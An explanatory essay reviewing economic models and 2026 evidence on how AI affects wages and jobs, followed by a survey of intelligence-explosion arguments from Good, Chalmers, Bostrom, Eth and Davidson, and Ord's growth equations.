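Many people who work on AI expect it to put a lot of people out of work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith explains to them why it might not. He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything, but he relies on comparative advantage, the principle that a producer should do whatever requires giving up the least other output. In his example, an AI doctor uses one unit of compute in an hour's appointment and produces $1,000 of value,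 while a human doctor produces $200. The same unit of compute could produce $2,000 if the AI did electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would waste $1,000, so the human gets the job although the AI is five times better at it.

This works only if compute is too scarce to do both. In the repost, Smith said that readers thought he was promising good jobs whatever happened, when he had claimed only that they were possible. Such jobs require some limit on AI that does not equally limit people, such as a shortage of chips or a law restricting data centres.

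A simpler example makes it easier to see what a person would earn. Suppose that an hour of AI time produces two reports and an hour of human time produces one of the same quality. If an AI-hour rents for $50, a report from the AI costs $25, and nobody will pay a person more than $25 an hour to write one. If compute grows until an AI-hour rents for $2, the limit drops to $1. In general,

highest wage = rent of an AI-hour × (human output per hour ÷ AI output per hour)

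Now suppose the AI can also design eight circuits an hour and the person one. She is half as productive as the AI at reports but only an eighth as productive at circuits, so her comparative advantage is in reports, whether an hour of the AI costs $50 or $2. Comparative advantage determines which job she does but not her wage, which depends on the price of renting the AI. *Why I'm worried about job loss* raises the same objection, that the principle implies nothing about the level of wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

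In reply to people who expect compute to become very cheap, Smith argues that more abundant AI makes society richer and raises its demand for AI, so the value of AI's best alternative use keeps rising without limit. But the rent of an AI-hour depends on its least valuable use, the one that would be dropped if there were an hour less, and that value can fall while total spending on AI rises. Suppose, in Smith's example, that engineers had all the compute they wanted and the last unit rented for $900. A patient who rented it for an AI doctor's appointment worth $1,000 would come out $100 ahead, so a human doctor whose appointment was worth $200 could charge at most $100. At a rent of $800 or less, the human doctor could not charge anything.

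The person's wage falls from $25 to $1 an hour, but the price of a report also falls to $1, so she can still buy one report with an hour's work. If everything she needed became cheaper at the same rate, she would be no poorer. She becomes poorer if she also needs things that stay expensive when compute becomes cheap, above all food, housing and energy.

Smith accepts this and compares it with the Colorado River, where farms take most of the water and households nearby sometimes run short. He is less worried about energy because chips have bottlenecks of their own. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, according to a rule of thumb called Rock's law, while energy prices have not changed much. As long as factories remain the main bottleneck, data centres will not use up the power that people need. This argument is reasonable for the near future, but it would fail if AI made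 chip factories much cheaper to build.

### Wages below subsistence

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from the things that stay scarce. He uses a standard equation for national output, here with land included:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which here is a · Y / L. An AI system that can do any job counts as a worker, so deploying such systems on a large scale hugely increases L.

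If, as a rough illustration, a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1, a tenfold increase in labour alone lowers wages by 60%. Barnett considers something like this possible in the short run because the world's supply of compute doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would take a monumental effort. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21%, entirely because the supply of land is fixed. Labour and capital would both have to grow a thousandfold to halve wages, and doubling A would offset that fall.

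Barnett therefore thinks that innovation could keep wages up for many years after AGI arrives. He is pessimistic about the long run because technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, adding AI workers to the same amount of land pushes wages down with nothing to offset the fall. If all workers were human, wages would stop falling at subsistence level, because hungry people die or have fewer children, which makes labour scarce again. AI systems need only electricity and hardware, so human wages could fall below that level.

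He puts the chance of wages below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He acknowledges that these are guesses, and they cannot be derived from the equation. In the equation, land's share of income also stays at c, however scarce land becomes. If labor and machines can't easily substitute for land, that share would rise and wages would fall faster than in the illustration. Wages would fall more slowly, or not at all, if AI found ways to grow food and generate power on much less land.

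Such wages would not necessarily cause starvation. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect most people to live much better even as their wages collapse, because they would have other income, such as returns on investments. Whether people would have that income depends on who owns the machines and what governments tax.

### The race between automation and investment

Barnett's equation treats AI as extra workers from the start and leaves out the period in which machines can do some tasks but not others. Korinek and Suh model that period. They rank all tasks by the compute a machine needs to perform them and let a threshold rise steadily through the ranking. People and machines are interchangeable in tasks below the threshold, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks also complement each other, so doing much more of one does little to make up for a shortage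 of another.

People earn more than machines as long as the tasks that need them are the scarce ones. If machines can do a share Φ of all tasks, K is the amount of capital and L is the amount of labour, this holds when

K / Φ > L / (1 − Φ)

The left side is the capital available for each automated task, and the right side is the labour available for each remaining task. Early automation raises wages because plentiful machines take over some of the work and people can concentrate on the rest. But as Φ grows, the machines cover more tasks and people are left with fewer. Eventually the two sides become equal. Some people then return to tasks that machines can also do, and a unit of labour earns no more than a unit of capital.

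Wages can collapse while nearly a tenth of all tasks still require a person. In an example with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are very poor substitutes for each other, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then fall by about 85% before the share reaches 91%. They end up at the level they would have been at with no automation, although output is eleven times higher.

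In practice capital would grow, because automation makes it more profitable and people invest more. The new machines make labour scarce again, which pulls wages back up. Korinek and Suh simulated this race between automation and investment under four assumptions about the tasks.

| Scenario | Tasks that machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Another 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
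| Baseline AGI | All of them after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All of them after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | A large share within a few years, but a long tail remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages can collapse even if machines never learn to do every task. With the values used in these simulations, faster automation speeds up wage growth as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow in the long run, but faster automation slows that growth. Above 18%, investment cannot keep up and wages collapse.

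Those percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because they depend on a very generous assumption that a unit of capital yields half its own value in output every year once labour is no longer scarce. The same assumption produces the long-run growth of 18% a year in the AGI scenarios. A lower yield would mean less investment, so slower automation would be enough to make wages collapse.

Korinek and Suh also vary the model's assumptions, which can raise or lower wages substantially. If a fixed resource such as minerals accounts for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labour loses its scarcity value after 25. If machines also automate research, rising productivity increases wages, even after a collapse. If workers differ in skill, a shrinking group whom machines cannot yet match may earn more and more while everyone else's pay collapses.

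Governments could also reserve some tasks for people. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who slowed automation from year 14 onwards could keep wages growing indefinitely. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would lose nearly all the output it could have had.

### Restrepo's ceiling on wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI can eventually do any paid work given enough compute, with robots where necessary, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He then divides work into two kinds. The economy must keep expanding bottleneck work, such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, to keep growing, or else the price of that work rises without limit. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without holding back growth or becoming ever more expensive. He suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and perhaps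 academic economics as examples.

Machines eventually take over or share all the bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, that part would stay fixed while compute expanded everything else, and moving some compute there would soon raise output. People may still do some of the supplementary work without machines, but only because their wages are low enough that compute is better used elsewhere. A hotel might keep its human receptionist for that reason, though a machine could do the job.

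Pay then has the same ceiling as in the example of the reports, which is the amount of compute needed to replace a person's skill multiplied by the price of compute. For the report writer, that is the price of half an AI-hour. People in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn less than the ceiling, since otherwise automating their jobs would be profitable. As compute grows, its price in terms of goods settles at a fixed level above zero rather than rising forever as Smith expects. Wages therefore level off while output keeps growing with compute, and the labour share approaches zero.

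That could take many years. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. All the world's computers would then equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, while there are about eight billion people. Compute would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match everyone, which would take about 16 years if it doubled every year, or 23 years on the higher estimate for the brain. But replacing a person's paid work may need far less compute than matching a whole brain, in which case the labour share would fall much sooner.

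Wages can be high even when the labour share is near zero, because that share may be a tiny part of an enormous economy. Restrepo argues that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. Suppose a small cross-section of the workforce moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way. They would earn their old wages there. But a competitive economy already arranges its workers to produce as much as possible, so moving them cannot raise total output. They must therefore have been producing, and earning, at least as much in the AGI economy before they moved.

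However, the old economy in this proof has no compute. Workers today earn more because they already use computers and other machines, which the zone would have to buy or do without. So the argument doesn't rule out a fall from today's wages. It fits with the simpler example from Korinek and Suh, in which wages collapse to the level they would have had without automation. The zone would also need land and energy. If those are scarce, it has to compete with the AGI economy for them, and total wages could fall below even their level in the old economy, as Barnett fears.

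How wages change on the way to full automation depends on whether compute or know-how is scarcer. If AI can do a task long before there is enough compute to make it worthwhile, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout, though people with particular skills may be worse off for a time. If compute is plentiful but the algorithm is missing, firms automate a task as soon as somebody finds out how. Pay can then drop suddenly, and it must drop for people whose last remaining task has just been automated.

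The result would change if compute stopped growing early, because people would keep some of the bottleneck work, which the economy cannot grow without, and their scarcity would keep their pay high. It also depends on Restrepo's claim that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist when an AI offered the equivalent of a team of the world's best at any hour. Some people surely would, and their preference would keep some supplementary jobs for humans. If they refused machines at any price for bottleneck work, pay for that work would have no upper limit.

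## What AI has done to jobs so far

Nothing like the wage collapses in these models has happened so far, and payroll records up to the middle of 2026 show no general loss of jobs. The clearest change is that firms are hiring fewer young people in occupations where AI is useful, though economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed monthly records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million American employees at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could do, and divided the ranking into fifths.

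Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. If the exposed occupations had grown at the same rate as the others, they would have had 110 workers in this age group for every 100 they had in November 2022. They had 89, which is 19% fewer. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

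The 19% gap among young workers arose because firms hired fewer of them, not because they dismissed more. Older workers in the same occupations show no such gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations grew by about 10%. Young workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the totals barely show the change.

Two patterns suggest that AI is contributing to the decline. First, the decline is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Anthropic's Claude do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it as a helper. Second, the trend differs between age groups. New graduates' knowledge comes largely from textbooks and written procedures, which language models have also learned from, while experienced workers know many things that nobody has written down.

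But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Employment in exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged for a time during the pandemic, and the gap is wider in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, an estimate too imprecise to rule out no effect. Some other problem facing graduates could explain why adjusting for education shrinks the gap so much, but so could AI, if it is best at what people learn at college.

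The evidence on pay is more mixed. The same payroll records show little change in base pay. Danish researchers who linked surveys of AI use to government records found hardly any effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT came out. But another American study found that starting pay for junior jobs at exposed firms fell by 6.3%. Freelancers are less protected than employees because they negotiate a new price for each piece of work. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), writers' monthly earnings on one online platform fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, although demand for freelance machine-learning programmers grew.

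### The rival explanation from remote work

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that economists have been too quick to blame AI, because the jobs AI can help with are mostly jobs people can do from home. Software developers and management consultants rank near the top on both measures, while electricians and janitors rank near the bottom. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.77, so a study that looks only at AI may pick up the effect of remote work.

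Remote work could hurt beginners in particular. A firm often hires a junior worker more for what she will be able to do in a few years than for what she can do now. If her seniors work from home, she learns more slowly and they find it harder to supervise her.

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million new hires from online CVs and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. When they considered AI alone, the junior share of new hires had fallen by about 5 percentage points by 2025 in jobs with well above average exposure to AI, relative to jobs with well below average exposure. Considering remote work alone gave about the same result. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had actually offered remote work in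 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and the gap they had found fell only from 18 points to 15. The payroll study counts how many young people hold a job, while Lambert and Schindler look at how firms divide their hiring between juniors and seniors. If a firm halved its hiring of both, it would employ fewer young people, but the junior share of its new hires would stay the same.

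The timing of the fall in junior hiring fits remote work better than AI. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the fall began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. The payroll gap kept widening until June 2026, but that doesn't necessarily point to AI, because a single lasting cut in hiring would have much the same effect. It would keep reducing the number of 22-to-25-year-olds on payrolls for about four years, until everyone hired before the cut had grown too old for the group.

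The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for College-Grad Unemployment*. Part of the bank's case is that young workers did worse than older ones even in occupations with the same exposure to AI. This is weak evidence against AI as a cause, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI harms young workers more than older ones in such occupations.

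Remote work probably explains a substantial part of the decline, but remote work and AI may also have combined to cause it. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work split office jobs into tasks that people hand over through a screen, which made those tasks easier to hand to a machine.

### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If AI were shutting graduates out of work altogether, their unemployment rate should have risen sharply when the class of 2026 left college. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such a rise in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer enrolled in education. They compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years, because graduates'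 unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

They found that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by almost two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

This is compatible with the payroll figures. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 2%, because jobs in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss. A graduate who wanted to be a data analyst and now works in a shop counts as employed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that 42% of recent graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, meaning they had jobs that do not normally require a degree. The survey also includes few people in such a narrow group,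 so it could easily miss a modest rise.

In June 2026 the unemployment rate was 5.7% for graduates and 4.1% for all workers, according to KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). But Employ America, a research group, notes that graduates were already doing worse than other workers before the pandemic. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also finds that unemployment has risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

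### Why large gains on tasks become small gains in output

AI has advanced furthest at writing software, so large effects should appear there first. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

A release also requires somebody to decide what to build, test it and fix what users complain about. If coding takes a share s of the total work and AI makes it k times faster, output is multiplied by

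1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Suppose coding takes up 36% of working time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180%. Total output then grows by 30%. Even if coding took no time at all, output would grow by only 56%, because the other 64% of the work would take as long as before. This hypothetical example shows how a very large gain on one task can produce only a modest gain overall.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output within a year. It measured output in pull requests, which are batches of changes that a developer submits for inclusion in a program. The average per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, but much of that rise coincided with other changes at the company. A comparison of developers' output before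 and after they started using AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone, put the gain at 46%. Two stricter methods gave a much smaller and less certain effect. The gain was concentrated in newer code.

Somebody normally reads each change before it goes into the program, but the number of changes grew twice as fast as the number of people reading them. The company mostly solved this by having AI review changes. Automated review rose from 19% to 84% of pull requests, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. Developers did not undo changes more often afterwards, so quality probably did not drop suddenly. But He and colleagues could not measure how much the extra code was worth. The company gave its developers unlimited access to the tools, so most firms will probably gain less.

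Many firms have not started using AI. In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it. The bureau changed its question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes, so figures from before and after the change cannot be treated as one trend. When the question stayed the same, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. Surveys of workers find that almost half use AI. This share can be higher than the share of firms because firms that use AI may employ more people than those that don't, and some employees use it without their employer's knowledge.

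### Tests that give AI paid work

Two tests designed to measure directly how much paid work AI can do produced very different results in 2025. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals then compared the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which was which. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the expert's nearly half the time.

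The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. An AI agent succeeds on a project only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

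The projects in the index are longer, averaging nearly 30 hours against about seven for a GDPval task, so a model has more chances to make a fatal mistake. They also involve far more images, sound and 3D design. GDPval gives the model clear instructions and the necessary files, so the model doesn't have to work out what the client wants. A report with one weak page can still beat a human's report, but a client will reject an animation if the file doesn't open.

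Models have improved a lot since then, so both scores understate what AI can do in late 2026. But even a perfect score on GDPval would not show that AI could replace an accountant, who also has to notice which tasks need doing and take responsibility for the result.

### Evidence about full replacement

Experienced workers in the occupations most exposed to AI have kept their jobs, which is fairly good evidence that AI was not replacing whole occupations by mid-2026. If AI could do everything a software developer does more cheaply, firms would have little reason to keep expensive senior developers. Firms may be slow to dismiss people, but the dismissals would probably have at least begun within three and a half years of ChatGPT's release.

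The record is much less informative about what happens next. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly for years before they collapse, so a decade of healthy wages would be little evidence against a later collapse. Most of these studies also compare workers who are more exposed to AI with those who are less exposed. If AI reduced demand for everyone's work equally, these comparisons would show no effect.

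Other features of the data could make AI look worse for jobs than it is. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* argues that job losses show up before job creation, because losses happen at existing firms while some new jobs come from firms that nobody has founded yet. The main ADP sample includes only firms that existed in January 2021, so it misses jobs at newer ones, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar results when they let firms enter and leave the sample. None of these studies has employment data later than August 2026, and models have continued to improve since.

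### Tegmark's career advice

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark advised young people to choose work that machines were bad at. He suggested asking whether a job requires dealing with people, needs creativity, or takes place in an unpredictable environment. His safer choices included nurse, teacher, hairdresser, lawyer, artist and programmer. He thought telemarketers, cashiers and truck drivers were at risk.

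The advice about working with people and in unpredictable places has held up well. KERA News reports that employment of home health aides, physical therapists and construction workers has been stable or growing. This is encouraging whichever explanation of the hiring decline is right, since work like roof repair can't be done remotely or by a language model.

Creativity has been a poorer guide to which jobs are safe from AI. Freelance writers were among the first to lose income, and young programmers are among the workers whose employment has fallen most clearly. Programming turned out to suit AI unusually well because a computer can check much of the work, although in 2017 Tegmark and others had expected programming jobs to be safe.

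Tegmark also advised people who go into law to be the attorney who counsels the client rather than the paralegal who reads thousands of documents. That fits the finding that experienced workers have done better than beginners. But a new graduate can't start as an experienced attorney, and reading documents is one way young lawyers gain experience. If firms give that work to AI, graduates will be able to follow his advice only where firms still pay beginners to learn.

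## How AI that improves AI could set off an intelligence explosion

Programming is part of the work of building AI, so a machine that programs well enough could help build its own successor. In Tegmark's story, the Omegas gave Prometheus this skill first because they believed an argument that Irving Good published in 1965. That argument has a gap, and much of the later work on intelligence explosions is about whether it can be filled.

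### Good's argument and its missing premise

In 1951 Alan Turing already thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser (2012) notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good proposed a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. His argument can be set out in five steps:

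1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine will be able to design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines will design better ones still, and so on.
5. So machine intelligence will explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called such a machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*).

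The argument for the first round of self-improvement is fairly strong. If people designed the machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design a better machine than itself. Good compares the machine with a single person, and thousands of people build a frontier model, but a company can run many copies of a machine once it has trained one.

In later rounds of self-improvement, each machine may be better than the last by a smaller margin or take longer to build. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion must therefore also assume that each improvement leaves the next one at least as easy to make. This can be true even if the problems get harder, as long as the machines get better at solving them fast enough.

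In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives an example of how AI could keep improving AI without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, which allows only 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Every machine is smarter than its designer, but even over endless generations the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

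In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the same premise by counting research papers. In their example, each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same computers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and then 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and then about 1.1 months. If that pattern continued forever, all the doublings together would take eight months. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the one before, because the number of researchers has doubled.

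### How Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom refined it

Chalmers divides the argument into three premises: there will be AI at the human level, then AI smarter than any person, and then AI as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last step depends on his proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is a stricter form of Good's missing premise. It could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if returns diminish, or if being smarter does not make a system a better designer. But the argument would still work if the thesis held for only a hundred steps, as long as those steps added up to superintelligence.

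Chalmers also restates the argument without assuming that intelligence has a single score. This version requires only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that tends to improve along with it. The argument becomes more robust but its conclusion weaker, since an explosion in programming would improve only the abilities linked to programming. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. If he is right, an explosion could fall short of Tegmark's "all intellectual tasks".

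Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how much a machine could improve its thinking by using that thinking to improve itself. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he looked for evidence in chess programs, economic growth and human evolution, and concluded that an explosion would occur and last "months or years, or days or seconds". The evidence from evolution is indirect at best, because natural selection produced much better brains, but those brains did not then make natural selection work any better. Evolution may therefore show how hard it is to improve a mind, but it doesn't show what happens when a mind improves itself.

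Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, expressed the question as a fraction in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's account, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists being improved. At first people supply nearly all of the effort. After what Bostrom calls the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so optimisation power grows as the system does. Whether progress then speeds up depends on how recalcitrance changes. The formula is close to a definition and gives no value for either quantity, but it separates two things that one can try to measure.

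### The growth equation

Economists have tried to measure both for human research, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation that they usually use:

dA/dt = k · Aʳ

A measures the AI's ability, dA/dt is how fast that ability is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much an increase in ability speeds up further progress. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

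| Exponent r | Time for each doubling, relative to the last | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | Infinite after 7.7 times the first doubling time |
| 2 | 0.5 | Infinite after twice the first doubling time |

If r is exactly 1, each doubling of A takes the same time, as with money earning a fixed rate of interest. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, although A never stops rising. If r is above 1, the doublings speed up so much that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call the date when A would become infinite a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects A to become infinite. The equation could still describe progress well for a long time and then fail before that date.

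### Where the exponent comes from

To work out r, Ord uses a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, since two teams may pursue the same idea. The exponent β is above zero and reflects how much harder ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If the number of researchers stays constant, A grows more slowly than an exponential. Human research has kept up its pace largely because the number of researchers has kept growing.

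Now suppose that AI does all the research, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute. The AI workforce is then compute times efficiency, L = C · A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, this is the growth equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 when λ is greater than β, meaning that a larger workforce speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it. Each better system also adds to the research workforce, which is the loop Good had in mind.

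If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.2. When efficiency doubles, so does the workforce, which then produces about 1.52 times as much research (2^0.6). But the next doubling is about 1.32 times as hard (2^0.4), so progress is about 1.15 times as fast (1.52/1.32) and the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling took six months, the sixth would take three months and the eleventh six weeks. The whole infinite series would take about 46 months. If λ and β were swapped, r would be 0.8 and each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

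### What the returns ratio has been so far

Eth and Davidson also use the letter r in the Forethought paper, but for the returns ratio, λ/β. This is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the worked case it is 1.5 rather than 1.2. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates. The returns ratio alone doesn't determine how quickly it accelerates. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the ratio is still 1.5, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87.

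Epoch AI estimated the ratio for image recognition by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the number of researchers grew. Its central estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a way of finding the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for how much practice a game-playing program needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

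Eth and Davidson raise these figures to a best guess of between 1 and 4, because the figures leave out some kinds of progress, such as models learning to do things that no earlier model could. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments, and an AI working on a fixed set of computers would not. Both adjustments are largely guesswork, and the final range includes 1, so the data do not establish whether Good's missing premise is true.

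Even with a ratio below 1, software could improve quickly for a while. Eth and Davidson calculate that with a ratio of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year before the slowdown became severe. That is perhaps comparable to a year of recent progress from software and chips together, and the improvement would start from machines that could already do AI research.

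### Faster than exponential without becoming infinite

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. In the growth equation, any r above 1 leads to one, but only because the equation uses a power of A. If A · log A replaces Aʳ, the doublings get faster, but their lengths shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these lengths has no limit, so infinitely many doublings can't fit into a finite time. Still, if the lengths were exactly those fractions of a year, 82 doublings would fit into the first five years.

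Growth of the form dA/dt = f(A) leads to a singularity if and only if the time each small gain takes adds up to a finite total. That total is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level of A to infinity.

Something like A · log A could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as that number grew, because they could use one another's findings. Ord admits that this requires rather special conditions, since it could easily fail if researchers duplicated work or new ideas became harder to find. If AI improved continuously, the possibility would have little practical importance.

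### Why generation time matters so much

But AI improves in steps. A company trains a model, and the model helps to design the next one, which must itself be trained before it can help. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. If it is fixed at three months, only 20 generations fit into five years. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at the end, however large the gain per generation. The same is true if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length, even a minute.

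A singularity therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, and quickly enough. Suppose the first generation takes 3 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before:

3 + 2.4 + 1.92 + 1.54 + … = 3 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 15 months

Infinitely many generations would finish within 15 months, so A would pass every limit even if each generation added only the same small amount. If the generations instead took 3, 3/2, 3/3 and 3/4 months, and so on, their total time would grow without limit, and there would be no singularity no matter how much each one added.

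Now suppose that no generation can take less than half a month, and that each one doubles A. The first nine generations take 13 months, and by then A is 512 times its starting value. By month 15, when A became infinite in the first calculation, four more generations have brought it to about 8,000 times its starting value. From then on A quadruples every month, which is fast but only exponential.

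Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop in 1985 in which each generation of computers takes less time to design than the last, and Yudkowsky repeated the idea in 1996. Computers double in speed every two years, so the first doubling after AI systems take over the design work takes two years. The AI designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole series ends after four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion to distinguish it from Good's intelligence explosion, since a mind could become faster without becoming smarter.

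Solomonoff assumed that everything in the loop speeds up along with the designers. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time between AI generations can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes AI better at research. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

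He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. While people do the research, A grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, generations get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generations can't get any shorter, A grows exponentially again, but at machine speed, and eventually levels off as improvements run out.

This makes it hard for outsiders to tell where an intelligence explosion is heading. Suppose AI's ability rises by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, there will never be a singularity, but someone relying on the usual equation could conclude that one was coming. Ord suggests that frontier companies might have to report their generation times, which is sensible because those times show how much further the loop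 could speed up.

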